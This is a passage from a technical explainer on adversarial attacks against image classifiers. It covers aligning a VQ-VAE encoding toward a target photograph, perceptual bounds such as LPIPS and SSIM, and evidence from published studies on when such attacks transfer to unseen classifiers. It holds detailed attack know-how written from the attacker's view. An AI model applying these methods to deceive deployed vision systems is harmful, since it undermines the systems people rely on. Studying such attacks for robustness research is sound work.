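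The two variants may fail for different reasons. The pixel variant may find patterns that shift this encoder's output but have no effect on any classifier. The code variant can only produce images that the decoder can generate, so as z approaches the sea lion's encoding, the image should visibly turn into a sea lion. If so, the attacker has to choose between a change that doesn't transfer and one that people can see.

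In the two-pixel example, a decoder can undo the encoder exactly by dividing the second number by 10, so the two objectives have the same solution. The variants differ in practice because real encoders discard information, and because only the pixel variant can use the many pixel patterns that never appear in a decoder's output.

The evidence for quirks is fairly strong, though it comes from classifiers. Sabour and colleagues repeated their attack on an untrained copy of Caffenet with random orthonormal weights. At FC7 with a budget of 10 steps, 12% of the distance remained, the same as for the trained network. With ordinary random weights, 26% remained. A small latent gap therefore doesn't prove that the altered image has gained any feature of the target that another network would respond to.

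Their transfer results fit this. When they gave images computed on one classifier to the others, those classifiers misclassified 54% of them on average, but usually not with the target image's label, so alignment mostly failed to transfer as a targeted attack. Those networks at least had similar training, most of them on ImageNet labels, whereas a VQ-VAE encoder and a classifier are trained for different objectives.

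On small autoencoders, however, the pixel variant sometimes changed the image visibly. Of the first 12 SVHN images whose encodings Kos and colleagues moved towards a zero's, two looked like zeros, and two more could pass for either digit depending on whether the viewer focused on the light or the dark areas. Tabacof and colleagues also needed heavy distortion. With UniTok, by contrast, changing pixel values by at most 8 steps out of 255 was enough to make the target appear in the reconstructions. This may be because larger and deeper encoders have more quirks to exploit.

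The other half of the argument is true in the extreme case of λ = 0, where the code variant ends at the target's encoding and the decoder outputs a picture of the sea lion. Even before the first step, the picture differs slightly from the original because a VQ-VAE's reconstruction is slightly blurry.

But changing an image's codes need not change its appearance much. Fan, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *One-Index Vector Quantization Based Adversarial Attack on Image Classification*, altered a single codebook index in images compressed by vector quantisation. On average across three classifiers, this caused misclassification of 55.9% of CIFAR-10 images and 77.4% of images from Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing. They found the index with an evolutionary search, which needs feedback from a classifier to rank its candidates. *Latent Transfer Attack* (2026) also changes a latent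 code and decodes it, but uses the loss of a surrogate classifier to guide the change.

The drift therefore comes mainly from the objective. An attacker with feedback from a classifier can look for a small change to the code that affects the label. Latent alignment is guided only by the photograph of the sea lion, and in the code variant each step that brings the encoding closer to the target's makes the picture look more like that photograph. The pixel variant can hide some of this change, so it seems the better choice for an attacker who needs the picture to still look like a pug, even if much of what it hides may be useless against the classifier.

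### Which sea lion

An attacker may have hundreds of sea lion photographs, and which one they use can determine whether the attack succeeds. On MNIST, Kos and colleagues compared aligning with one random image of the target digit to aligning with the average code of all training images of that digit. The table gives the range of targeted success rates across the nine source digits for five of the ten target digits.

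| Target digit | One random image | Average code |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 65–100% |
| 3 | 0–55% | 47–100% |
| 6 | 100% | 53–100% |
| 8 | 0% | 12–100% |
| 9 | 83–100% | 28–97% |

Kos and colleagues call the two approaches similarly effective, but the results vary a lot by digit. Targeting a single image worked better than targeting the average if the image was a good one, but a bad image made the attack fail. With the image used for 8, the classifier labelled no source digit as an 8. The attack still changed the labels of all the source digits except the 0s, which all kept theirs. The classifier probably labelled the reconstruction of this 8 as a 0, so the attack turned the other digits into 0s instead of 8s.

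An attacker with a public VQ-VAE can check for this beforehand by decoding the target's encoding and viewing the result. If the reconstruction is no longer recognisable as a sea lion, the encoding is a poor target. The check can miss failures, because the hidden classifier may give a different label to a reconstruction that looks right to a person.

The attacker can also encode every candidate and pick the one whose encoding is closest to the pug's, which leaves less distance to cover. With a grid encoder, this favours photographs where the sea lion is about the same size as the pug and in about the same place. It also favours photographs with a similar background, whose encodings may be close to the pug's for reasons unrelated to the animal.

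Averaging probably works less well on a grid of embeddings than it did on MNIST, where the digits are centred and a single vector of 50 numbers describes each image. Sea lions face left in some photographs and right in others, so the average embedding at each position would mix heads, tails and water.

The target doesn't have to be the encoding of any image. *LOTS about Attacking Deep Features* (2016) describes an attack on a network's internal features that accepts any vector as its target. One option is a point on the straight line between the two encodings:

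z(τ) = (1 − τ) · E(x) + τ · E(xₜ)

The encoding to aim for is the pug's at τ = 0 and the sea lion's at τ = 1. Aiming halfway and raising λ both reduce the changes to the image, but in different ways. In the two-pixel example, a target at τ = 0.5 halves both changes at any value of λ, whereas raising λ mostly removes the change to the first pixel. An attacker who worries about quirks might therefore prefer a nearer target with a small penalty, if the picture still passes as a pug.

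The attacker could also use a direction that represents a concept instead of a particular photograph. They would subtract the average encoding of dogs from that of sea lions and add a fraction of the difference to the pug's encoding. *LatentPoison* (2017) reports a related attack on a VAE that adds a learned change to a face's encoding to switch it from "no smile" to "smile". The attack penalizes the L1 or L2 norm of this change, which only indirectly limits how different the face looks.

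*Generating Realistic, Diverse, and Fault-Revealing Inputs with Latent Space Interpolation* (2025) uses a VQ-VAE to generate images for testing neural networks. The method encodes two images, interpolates between their continuous embeddings, and then quantises and decodes the result. To keep the new images realistic, the encoder trains against a discriminator that compares the interpolated embeddings with the original ones. An attacker who uses a public encoder unchanged would skip that training and might get less realistic images.

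Quantisation also makes the path between two images uneven. In the earlier toy codebook, an embedding that moves from 0.05 to 0.55 changes its code only at τ = 0.9, while one at another position that moves from 0.45 to 0.95 changes at τ = 0.1. Halfway along, the first position still has the pug's code and the second already has the sea lion's. The decoder smooths the joins, but its input mixes codes from the two photographs, so a person may well notice a flipper where the pug's leg should be.

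## Keeping the change hard to see

Replacing the pug's leg with a flipper would reveal the attack. The second term of the objective, λ · d(x + δ, x), is meant to prevent such changes. In the two-pixel example, d was squared pixel distance, but that is a poor guide to what people notice in real photographs, so the attack uses a perceptual distance instead.

### Equal distances, different pictures

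Two altered copies of an image can be equally far from the original in both L∞ and L2 distance, yet the change can be easier to see in one of them. For example, if every colour value in a 224 by 224 photograph of the pug in front of a plain wall goes up by 8 steps out of 255, the photograph just looks slightly longer exposed. If each value instead goes up or down by 8 steps at random, grain appears all over the wall.

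The peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) doesn't separate them either, because it only converts the mean squared pixel error to decibels, and both copies score 30.1 dB. Pixel distances can also be large when two pictures look the same. Nobody will notice if a photograph shifts one pixel to the left, but the pixel values along the edges of objects can change a lot. Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, name blurring and spatial shifts as cases where L2 and PSNR don't match human vision.

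The structural similarity index (SSIM) does tell the two copies apart. It compares the brightness, contrast and pattern of matching patches, and identical patches score 1:

SSIM = (2μ₁μ₂ + c₁)(2σ₁₂ + c₂) / ( (μ₁² + μ₂² + c₁)(σ₁² + σ₂² + c₂) )

Here μ is a patch's mean, σ² is its variance and σ₁₂ is the covariance of the two patches. The constants c₁ and c₂, usually about 6.5 and 58.5, keep the fraction stable when a denominator is close to zero. Suppose the wall's values average 120 with a standard deviation of 5. The brighter copy scores 0.998 and the grainy copy scores 0.63. In fur with the same average and a standard deviation of 40, the grainy copy scores 0.98, because 8 steps of grain add little to the variation already there.

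### How LPIPS compares two images

LPIPS (Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity), which Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2018, compares the activations that the two images produce inside a trained image classifier, such as AlexNet or VGG. The classifier's weights stay fixed.

Both images go through the network, and LPIPS uses the activations from several layers. At each position in a layer, the activations form a vector with one number per channel, where a channel is the output of one filter. LPIPS divides each vector by its length. For each position it then subtracts one image's vector from the other's, multiplies each channel's difference by a learned weight, and adds up the squares. Averaging over the positions gives one number per layer, and the sum of these numbers is the distance:

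d(x₁, x₂) = Σₗ (1/Nₗ) Σₚ ‖ wₗ ⊙ (ŷ₁ − ŷ₂) ‖₂²

Nₗ is the number of positions p in layer l, ŷ₁ and ŷ₂ are the two normalised vectors at a position, wₗ holds the learned weights, and ⊙ means channel-by-channel multiplication.

Suppose a layer has two channels, and at one position the original image gives (3, 4) and the altered image gives (4, 3). Both vectors have length 5, so normalisation turns them into (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6). With channel weights of 1 and 0.5, this position adds 0.2² + 0.1² = 0.05 to the layer's sum. If the altered image had given (6, 8), the position would add nothing, because normalisation removes differences in length.

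The weights come from human judgements in the Berkeley-Adobe perceptual patch similarity dataset (BAPPS). People looked at a reference patch and two distorted versions, and chose the version that looked more like the reference. The dataset covers traditional distortions, distortions from neural networks, and errors from real software for tasks such as deblurring and colourisation, but not adversarial attacks.

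*Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics* (Ghildyal and Liu, 2023) reports how well several metrics match these choices. On the full validation set of 36,344 samples, LPIPS with AlexNet scores 69.8%, compared with 63.1% for SSIM and 63.2% for L2. People often disagreed, which limits how high any metric can score. On the 12,227 samples where the vote was unanimous, LPIPS scores 92.4%, SSIM 80.8% and L2 79.7%.

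### A fixed penalty or a hard bound

A fixed λ sets how much of the latent gap the attack must close to justify each unit of visible change, but the total visible change can still vary widely between pairs of photographs. A hard bound instead caps the total, measured as perceptual distance, at ε.

For example, suppose one number δ ≥ 0 describes the change to the image, the latent gap is (1 − δ)², and the perceptual distance is δ. The table gives, for each of three penalties, the δ that minimises the gap plus that penalty. The third penalty applies only to the part of the distance above a bound of 0.3.

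| λ | Penalty λδ² | Penalty λδ | Penalty λ · max(0, δ − 0.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.09 | 0 | 0.30 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.30 |

If λ is too small, nearly the whole change remains, and a photograph of a pug will have visible noise or start to look like a sea lion. If λ is too large, the first two penalties leave the image almost or exactly as it was, and the hidden classifier will presumably still label it a pug. With the third penalty, every λ from 1.4 upwards gives the same result, so the attacker only has to make λ large enough.

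The right λ for an ordinary penalty also depends on the encoder. The latent gap of TiTok-BL128 is a sum of 8,192 squared differences, while LPIPS distances in published attacks are often below 0.1. A λ that works well with one encoder may have no noticeable effect with another.

Laidlaw and colleagues developed two attacks for the bounded problem. They permit any image whose LPIPS distance from the original is at most ε, and they call this set of images the neural perceptual threat model. A threat model defines what an attacker may do. Their version of LPIPS omits the learned weights and takes the square root of the sum, so a distance of 0.5 on their scale corresponds to 0.25 in the formula above with all weights set to 1.

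The Lagrangian Perceptual Attack (LPA) uses the third kind of penalty:

maximise over x′: L(x′, y) − λ · max(0, d(x′, x) − ε)

Here L is the highest logit among the wrong classes minus the logit of the correct class y. The attack starts with λ = 0.01 and runs gradient ascent. If the image is outside the bound, the attack multiplies λ by 10 and runs again, for up to five runs in all. If the image is still outside after the last run, the attack projects it back to the bound.

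Perceptual Projected Gradient Descent (PPGD) follows ordinary PGD, but with LPIPS both the step and the projection are harder to compute. The best small step is proportional to

(JᵀJ)⁻¹ g

where g is the gradient of L with respect to the pixels and J is the Jacobian of the LPIPS network's normalised activations. The inverse makes the step larger in directions to which the LPIPS network responds weakly. For a 224 by 224 image, JᵀJ has 150,528 rows and as many columns, so Laidlaw and colleagues never compute the inverse and instead approximate the step with five rounds of the conjugate gradient method. To project, they use the gradient of the distance to estimate how far back the image has to move, and repeat until it is within the bound. This usually takes two or three corrections.

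Both attacks are untargeted and need the classifier's gradients. To use either one for latent alignment, the attacker would replace L with the negative of the latent gap. A bound should suit an attacker who cannot query the classifier, because searching over λ only requires checking whether the image is within ε. The attacker can choose ε by looking at a few altered pictures.

### What people noticed

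A bound on LPIPS is useful only if LPIPS reflects what people notice in adversarial images, which differ from the distortions in BAPPS. Laidlaw and colleagues tested this with online participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Participants saw a photograph and an altered version in random order, each for one second, separated by a quarter-second blank. They then said whether the two were the same or different.

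The altered images came from seven attacks at three strengths each. Five limited L2 distance, L∞ distance, changes to the image's JPEG encoding, small spatial distortions or recolouring, and the other two were LPA and PPGD. Participants gave 14,000 answers on 2,800 pairs. They answered "different" 4.1% of the time when the two images were identical.

When LPIPS used AlexNet, the average LPIPS distance of an attack's images correlated with the share of "different" answers at r = 0.94. Even LPIPS on an untrained network did better than L2. This is good evidence for using LPIPS to compare attacks, but because the correlation is between averages, it is weaker evidence about whether a particular altered image will go unnoticed. The test was also stricter than most real situations, because participants saw the original, while someone who receives only the altered image has nothing to compare it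 with.

The bound may be stricter than the attacker needs, too, since a person can recognise a pug through a good deal of visible noise.

Within such bounds, an attacker with the classifier's gradients can make it misclassify almost any image. On ImageNet-100, which has 100 of ImageNet's classes, LPA reduced the accuracy of every classifier that Laidlaw and colleagues tested to 2.4% or less, including those they had trained on perceptually bounded attacks.

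### When LPIPS itself is wrong

LPIPS is a neural network, and small changes to its input can alter its output, just as they can alter a classifier's. Ghildyal and Liu took the 12,227 BAPPS samples in which people had voted unanimously on which of two distorted patches was closer to the reference. In each sample, they altered the patch that the metric placed closer until the metric placed the other one closer, though a person would still make the same choice as before.

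The table shows how often the attacks succeeded, counting only samples on which the metric had matched people's judgments. PGD could change each pixel value by just under 4 steps out of 255. The one-pixel attack changes a single pixel of a 64 by 64 patch and needs only the metric's output, not its gradients. DISTS is a learned metric from 2020 that compares structure and texture.

| Metric | Agreement with people before the attack | Judgements that PGD flipped | Judgements that one pixel flipped |
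|---|---|---|---|
| L2 | 79.7% | 24% | 43% |
| SSIM | 80.8% | 54% | 18% |
| LPIPS (AlexNet) | 92.4% | 78% | 82% |
| LPIPS (VGG) | 89.8% | 88% | 66% |
| DISTS | 91.3% | 21% | 67% |

LPIPS agrees with human judgments of image similarity much more often than L2 or SSIM does, but it is also easier to fool. DISTS shows that a metric can agree with people without being as easy to fool, at least under PGD.

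Ghildyal and Liu also made adversarial images against LPIPS with AlexNet and tested them on other metrics. Their strongest attack, which shifted pixels slightly and then ran 20 rounds of PGD, flipped 43% of the judgements of LPIPS with VGG and 33% of those of DISTS. It flipped fewer for two metrics from 2022, 21% for the transformer-based Swin-IQA and 13% for the AlexNet version of ST-LPIPS, Ghildyal and Liu's shift-tolerant variant of LPIPS.

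All of these attacks produce a large LPIPS distance with a change that people can't see. The opposite error, a visible change with a small LPIPS distance, would help the latent attack, but these experiments didn't look for it. There is still reason to expect such errors. The loop takes many steps that close the latent gap while keeping LPIPS low, so it will tend to find any changes that LPIPS underrates. PPGD does this directly through its choice of step. But Laidlaw and colleagues included LPA and PPGD images in their human study, and LPIPS still correlated well with what people noticed. A cautious attacker would check the result with a second metric or by eye.

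### How attacks with a perceptual goal perform

Nafi, Rahaman and colleagues (2025), in *DASH*, combine ten existing attacks, including FGSM, PGD and the L2 attack of Carlini and Wagner, under a perceptual penalty. Nafi and colleagues presented the work at CVPR, a computer vision conference, in 2026. At each stage, every base attack alters the current image, and a weighted average of the results goes on to the next stage. Training adjusts these weights to minimise

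1.3 · F(x′)_y + 1.0 · (1 − SSIM(x, x′))

where F(x′)_y is the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label. The main tests are white-box and untargeted, on classifiers that had already undergone adversarial training. The table shows results for one of these on CIFAR-100, a set of very small photographs in 100 classes. The average covers the attack with no cleaning and with four methods of cleaning the image before classification. AdvAD and DiffAttack use diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step.

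| Attack | Success, no cleaning | Average success | SSIM | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner | 100.0% | 84.1% | 0.944 | 0.0153 |
| AutoAttack | 82.6% | 76.8% | 0.921 | 0.0167 |
| DiffAttack | 77.5% | 77.2% | 0.912 | 0.0169 |
| AdvAD | 82.2% | 79.1% | 0.832 | 0.0288 |
| DASH | 100.0% | 99.8% | 0.944 | 0.0139 |

When no defence cleans the image, a well-tuned version of Carlini and Wagner's 2016 attack, which penalises only L2 distance, does as well as DASH and clearly better than the two diffusion attacks. DASH does better when a defence does clean the image. Nafi and colleagues' explanation is that Carlini and Wagner's loss stops driving the image further from the correct label once the label has changed, whereas DASH's loss keeps lowering the correct label's probability. On ImageNet, DASH averaged 97.0% success with an SSIM of 0.965, compared with 85.0% and 0.978 for Carlini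 and Wagner's attack, so the extra success came with slightly more visible change.

The trade-off between success and perceptual distance is clearer when the number of stages varies. On the same CIFAR-100 classifier, one stage gave an average success rate of 51.9% at an LPIPS of 0.0027, and two stages gave 99.5% at 0.0115. Using five stages instead of two raised success by only about half a percentage point, to 99.98%, but nearly doubled the LPIPS, to 0.0209.

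An attacker can also try to keep the picture natural without any perceptual penalty. In *SPAT*, Swain, Kumar and colleagues (2023) encode an image with an autoencoder, use the classifier's gradients to change the code within an L∞ bound, and decode the result. They aim for a low LPIPS distance but bound only the change to the code. They warn that people may also see the resulting image as a different class, in which case it is no longer an adversarial example. To make this less likely, they train the autoencoder with class labels so that the codes of different classes lie further apart, a protection that an ordinary public VQ-VAE lacks.

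### Does the penalty remove what would transfer?

To get a hidden classifier to label an image as a sea lion, the attack has to change the features that the classifier uses. LPIPS measures changes in the features of AlexNet or VGG, networks usually trained on ImageNet labels. If the hidden classifier relies on similar features, the LPIPS penalty works against the attack, as in the two-pixel example, and favours changes that affect the VQ-VAE's encoder but no classifier.

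The conflict isn't absolute, because a small distance in features can still be enough to change a label. Laidlaw and colleagues produced adversarial examples even when they used the classifier under attack to compute the LPIPS bound. But they had that classifier's gradients, so they could use the permitted distance efficiently. Latent alignment doesn't have those gradients, so it probably wastes much of the distance the bound allows.

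In a supplement to *DASH*, Nafi and colleagues come close to testing the effect. They replaced the SSIM penalty with an LPIPS penalty on the CIFAR-100 classifier from the table, and average success barely changed, rising from 99.77% to 99.84%. Oddly, the images' LPIPS distance also rose, from 0.0139 to 0.0155, perhaps because the two penalties weren't equally strong. These figures are for the classifier whose gradients the attack used, so they don't show how an LPIPS penalty affects transfer.

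The attack transferred fairly well with the SSIM penalty. Two other convolutional networks misclassified 89.6% and 79.7% of the images computed on that classifier, and a transformer misclassified 70.6%. Any wrong label counted as an error. All the networks were adversarially trained on CIFAR-100, and such networks tend to make more mistakes on unaltered images, so the attack may not have caused all of these errors. The results suggest that an untargeted attack can include a perceptual penalty and still transfer between similar classifiers, which is much easier than using an autoencoder to make a classifier output a specific label, such as "sea lion".

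A direct test would run the same latent alignment with L2, SSIM and LPIPS penalties, adjust each until people noticed the changes equally often, and then count how often an unseen classifier gave the target label. It should also compare these attacks with one that uses AlexNet as an ordinary surrogate and raises its sea lion logit. An attacker who can compute LPIPS already has most of a classifier trained on ImageNet and could download the complete AlexNet just as easily, so the VQ-VAE is only useful if it does better than that surrogate.

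## Why the altered image may fool a classifier the attacker never saw

The attack's objective does not include the hidden classifier, so the method assumes that a change moving the encoder's output towards its output for the sea lion will also move the classifier's features towards the class "sea lion".

For one small step, the assumption can be written down. Let m be the hidden classifier's logit for "sea lion" minus its logit for "pug", and let g be the gradient of m with respect to the pixels. The attack's first step changes the image by δ = η·Jᵀr, where J is the encoder's Jacobian, r = E(xₜ) − E(x) is the difference between the two encodings, and η is a small step size. To a first approximation, m then changes by

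g · δ = η · (J g) · r

The direction g is the one in which changing the pixels helps most against the classifier, and the vector J g is how the encoding would move if the attacker could change them that way. The step helps only if J g points at least partly towards the sea lion's encoding. The attacker can compute J and r but not g.

In the two-pixel example with λ = 10, the attack worked against a classifier that depended on the second pixel and failed against one that depended on the first.

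### Arguments for and against

The main argument for transfer is that networks trained on photographs tend to learn similar features. An encoder has to record edges, colours and textures to rebuild a picture, and a classifier uses many of the same features to recognise one. Gonçalves, Miyazaki and Omachi (2025), in *Breaking Dataset Boundaries*, cite earlier findings that the middle layers of different networks have similar activation patterns, even across datasets and tasks. *Latent Transfer Attack* gives a similar explanation for why its images transfer so well from the classifier VGG16.

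Compression may help too. The original VQ-VAE's reconstructions are slightly blurry, so fine detail is probably among the first things it loses. Mostly low-frequency structure remains, meaning shapes and shading that change slowly across the picture. Low-frequency changes seem more likely to affect many networks than a fine pattern that exploits one network's quirks. *On Generating Transferable Targeted Perturbations* (Naseer, Khan and colleagues, 2021) slightly blurs the altered images during training, which improved targeted transfer. But the alignment loop can still exploit fine patterns that only the encoder responds to, so an attacker who wants smooth changes would have to blur δ on every pass.

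The main argument against transfer is that training for reconstruction doesn't reward the encoder for separating pugs from sea lions. Aiming at a point in one model's latent space is also a problem. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) compares attacks that alter a classifier's input pixels with attacks that alter the activations in one of its hidden layers. The pixel attacks often transferred to other classifiers, while the hidden-layer attacks transferred little or not at all, probably because classifiers take the same pixels as input but their internal features are organized differently. Latent alignment falls between these cases because it changes the pixels, which all classifiers share, to reach a target in the VQ-VAE's own latent space.

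### A no-box attack with twenty images

The most direct evidence on autoencoders as surrogates is the no-box study by Li and colleagues. They trained each surrogate on at most 20 images, which came from two classes and included the image under attack. They first tried ordinary classifiers, which memorised these images and learned little that applied to new ones. They then trained autoencoders on several tasks.

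One task was to reproduce the input. Two others also needed no labels: the autoencoder had to turn a rotated image upright, or reassemble an image cut into four shuffled tiles. The most successful task used the labels. Li and colleagues picked one picture from each class at random as its prototype, and trained the autoencoder to output that prototype for every image in the class:

minimise (1/n) Σᵢ ‖ D(E(xᵢ)) − p(yᵢ) ‖²

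Here n is the number of images, E and D are the encoder and decoder, yᵢ is the class of image xᵢ, and p(yᵢ) is the prototype of that class. If the classes were pugs and sea lions, the decoder would have to output the same prototype pug for every image of a pug. To make this possible, the encoder's output must include which class the image belongs to.

The attack first changed the image over 200 steps so that the decoder's output moved away from the correct prototype and towards prototypes of the other class. Then, over another 100 steps, it pushed the encoder's output further in the direction the first 200 steps had moved it.

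Li and colleagues altered 5,000 ImageNet photographs and gave them to eight ImageNet classifiers, which averaged 87.6% accuracy on the originals. The table shows the classifiers' average accuracy on the altered images, so lower numbers mean a stronger attack.

| Surrogate | Used labels | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.08 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier, 20 images | yes | 81.3% | 81.6% |
| Autoencoder, plain reconstruction | no | 57.8% | 65.1% |
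| Autoencoder, shuffled tiles | no | 46.0% | 54.4% |
| Autoencoder, rotated images | no | 45.4% | 53.4% |
| Autoencoder, prototypes | yes | 33.9% | 45.7% |
| Autoencoder, prototypes, 20 decoders | yes | 31.3% | 43.1% |
| ResNet-50, 1.2 million images | yes | 36.3% | 39.2% |

At the larger budget, the autoencoder with 20 decoders, each trained on its own pair of prototypes, did better than a ResNet-50 trained on the same 1.2 million images as the hidden classifiers. It did worse at the smaller budget. Both budgets are large, about 25 and 20 steps out of 255, and the larger one sometimes left visible ripples.

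Li and colleagues also report that the attack works reasonably well with only ten training images, or even two.

Each surrogate for faces was trained on ten images of two people. Against FaceNet, a network that checks whether two photographs show the same person, these prototype autoencoders worked better than a surrogate trained on a large set of faces. Clarifai's commercial celebrity recogniser identified all the original photographs correctly, but its accuracy on images altered using the autoencoders fell to 15.4% at ε = 0.1 and 33.7% at ε = 0.08. Images computed on ArcFace, a face recognition network trained on millions of pictures, reduced it to 14.3% and 21.9% respectively.

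All of these results are untargeted. The celebrity recogniser, for instance, only had to stop giving the right name.

One variant in the supplement comes close to latent alignment. It skips the first stage and pushes the encoder's output towards its output for a real picture from the other class. The eight classifiers averaged 32.5% accuracy on these images, compared with 31.3% for the full attack, so using a real picture as the target lowered accuracy almost as much as using the gradient-based first stage. However, the encoder had learned from prototypes, and Li and colleagues didn't count how often the classifiers gave the target picture's label.

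A standard VQ-VAE resembles the plain autoencoder in the table, though it has trained on far more images. The autoencoder's result is mildly encouraging for the attacker, because accuracy fell by 30 points even though the autoencoder trained without labels.

### Why the chosen label usually gets lost

Untargeted attacks transfer far more often than targeted ones, even between ordinary classifiers. When Liu and colleagues computed untargeted images on one of their five networks, each of the others mislabelled between 61% and 95% of them. When they aimed for a chosen label with about the same amount of distortion, the other networks gave that label to at most 4% of the images, and allowing more distortion didn't help.

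Maps of how five networks label images near one photograph suggest why an altered image may fool a classifier the attacker never saw. The region where a network gives the correct label had much the same outline for all five, so an image that one network mislabelled was often mislabelled by the others too. Further from the photograph, the networks disagreed about which wrong label to give, even the three ResNets, which differ mainly in depth. An attacker can therefore expect an unseen classifier to mislabel the image, but has much less control over which wrong label it gives.

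Liu and colleagues also found that the gradients of different networks were almost at right angles to each other. Attacks may still transfer between such networks. Two random directions in an image with 150,528 colour values have a typical cosine of only about 0.003, so the cosine between two gradients can be close to zero and still well above chance, and many small steps can add up.

Their remedy was to compute each image on four networks at once, and they tested it on the fifth. The fifth network gave the chosen label for 11% of the images when it was GoogLeNet, 24% when it was VGG-16, and 38% to 46% when it was one of the three ResNets. The ResNets were probably fooled most often because the four surrogates included the other two ResNets. On Clarifai's general image tagger, using four networks instead of one raised the share of images with tags close to the target from 2% to 18%.

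An attacker could apply the same idea to latent alignment by closing the latent gap on several public tokenizers at once. This should remove some changes that only one encoder responds to. Judging by the ResNet figures, it probably works best when some of the surrogates resemble the hidden classifier, but no tokenizer trained only for reconstruction resembles a classifier very closely.

Naseer and colleagues blame the poor transfer of chosen labels on attacks that follow one network's class boundaries, which differ between networks. They instead train a generator, a network that takes any photograph and outputs an altered version, separately for each target class. A fixed, pretrained network compares the altered photographs with about 1,300 real pictures of the class. The generator learns to minimise

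KL(P′‖Q) + KL(Q‖P′)

where P′ and Q are the fixed network's outputs, turned into probabilities, for the altered photographs and the real pictures, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ. Matching a single sea lion's pose or background wouldn't help much across 1,300 pictures, so the generator should learn what the pictures have in common. It also trains on rotated, cropped and recoloured copies of the source photographs, which clearly improved transfer.

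With a perturbation budget of 16/255 and VGG19 as the fixed network, WideResNet-50-2 gave the target label to 32.6% of the altered ImageNet photographs, averaged over ten target classes. The best earlier generator reached 8.4%, and the best attack that optimised each image separately reached 2.0%. Replacing VGG19 with ResNet-50 raised the 32.6% to 78.3%, so the choice of fixed network matters at least as much as the choice of method.

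For these figures, the generator still learns from a classifier's scores for the target, because a network trained with ImageNet labels outputs scores for 1,000 classes. Naseer and colleagues' description of the approach as independent of class boundaries is therefore only partly true here.

Matching many pictures works well, which suggests that aiming at a single photograph may work less well, because its encoding includes a particular pose and background.

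### Taking a picture instead of a label

Two later attacks do accept a single picture as the target. In both, a generator takes the source and target images and produces the change in one pass, so the attacker doesn't have to run a new optimisation for every pair.

Sun, Yuan and colleagues (2024) call their version GAKer in *Any Target Can be Offense*. They remove the final layer of a pretrained classifier and train the generator to make the altered image's features point in the same direction as the target image's. A second loss term does the same for the features of the perturbation alone. They train the generator on pictures from 200 ImageNet classes, then test it with target pictures from the other 800.

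CD-MTA, the attack Gonçalves and colleagues introduced, compares features in a middle layer of the classifier and keeps track of their positions in the image. A second loss compares the altered image and the target image in the generator's encoder.

The table gives targeted success rates for the 800 classes not used to train the generators. Both attacks used ResNet-50 as the surrogate and a budget of 16/255. A classifier guessing at random would match the target 0.1% of the time.

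| Hidden classifier | GAKer | CD-MTA |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 23.1% | 56.9% |
| DenseNet-121 | 23.8% | 34.6% |
| VGG-19 | 26.0% | 33.4% |
| GoogLeNet | 11.5% | 18.9% |
| Inception-v3 | 5.9% | 7.0% |
| DeiT (transformer) | 5.0% | 15.1% |
| ViT (transformer) | 1.4% | 8.9% |

Aiming at the features of one picture can therefore produce the intended label on a classifier the attacker never saw. This is encouraging for latent alignment, but the features came from a classifier trained on ImageNet photographs. That classifier had already learned the 800 classes that were new to the generators. Gonçalves and colleagues object that GAKer runs each target picture through the classifier during the attack. CD-MTA uses the classifier only in training, but its ImageNet results still benefit from a surrogate that has learned all 1,000 classes.

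A harder test uses hidden classifiers trained on different datasets, with labels the surrogate never learned. When the surrogate and the hidden classifier both used the ResNet-50 architecture, CD-MTA succeeded 9.1% of the time on 200 species of birds, 13.4% on aircraft models and 8.9% on cars. Guessing would give 1% or less on all three. The results on datasets with ten classes are less convincing. CD-MTA scored 19.3% on SVHN's house numbers, 11.8% on CIFAR-10 and 6.7% on STL-10, the last two being sets of small photographs. Guessing would give about 10% on each.

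Gonçalves and colleagues also removed each of CD-MTA's two losses in turn. When they dropped the loss on the surrogate classifier's features and aligned images only in the generator's own encoder, targeted success fell below 1% for every surrogate setting and hidden classifier. They conclude that the generator needs guidance from a surrogate classifier.

This result should worry the VQ-VAE attacker most. The comparison isn't exact, because that encoder was trained together with the generator and had no separate task, such as reconstruction, to make its features meaningful. A VQ-VAE already trained to compress a large collection of photographs might do better, but it would have to do much better to compete with an ordinary surrogate.

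The encoder loss was more useful when added to the surrogate classifier's feature loss than on its own. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, adding it raised the success rate from 4.1% to 8.9% on ViT and from 7.9% to 15.1% on DeiT, though it made little difference with DenseNet-121. A VQ-VAE might therefore be more useful alongside a surrogate classifier than in place of one, especially if the hidden classifier has a different architecture from the surrogate.

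Layer depth also mattered, and CD-MTA transferred best when it used ResNet-50's features on a 14 by 14 grid. Gonçalves and colleagues suggest that earlier layers don't separate the content well enough and that later ones are too closely tied to the surrogate's classes. The original VQ-VAE has few convolutional layers, so its features are probably closer to those of the early layers. A deeper tokenizer could avoid this problem only if its training favored representing objects.

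Newer attacks have much higher success rates when the attacker knows the target classes in advance. *Rethinking Target Label Conditioning in Adversarial Attacks* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) uses the image generator Stable Diffusion to turn each target label into a grid of latent numbers. A perturbation generator, trained to raise a surrogate classifier's probability for the target, takes this grid as input. With ResNet-152 as the surrogate and a perturbation budget of 16/255, the attack succeeded 87.9% of the time on DenseNet-121 and 39.6% on the transformer ViT-B, averaged over eight target classes.

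Attacks other than generators have also improved. In the same comparison, a 2025 attack called Everywhere, which optimises each image separately, reached 74.2% on DenseNet-121, while an older attack that raises the target's logit reached 12.7%. On ViT-B, they reached only 11.8% and 2.1%.

Liu, Peng and colleagues also put sea lions into a photograph of a trench coat. ResNet-152 gave "sea lion" a probability of 0.87, and 0.99 when they added more sea lions. When they covered the buttons on the original coat, the network's top prediction became "lab coat". Targeted attacks may therefore need to reproduce the target's features in enough places, including the details that distinguish it from similar classes. For latent alignment, a target photograph full of sea lions might work better than one with a single animal. If the code is too blurry to preserve the whiskers, the classifier could predict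 a different animal.

### Does the encoder's training decide whether the attack transfers?

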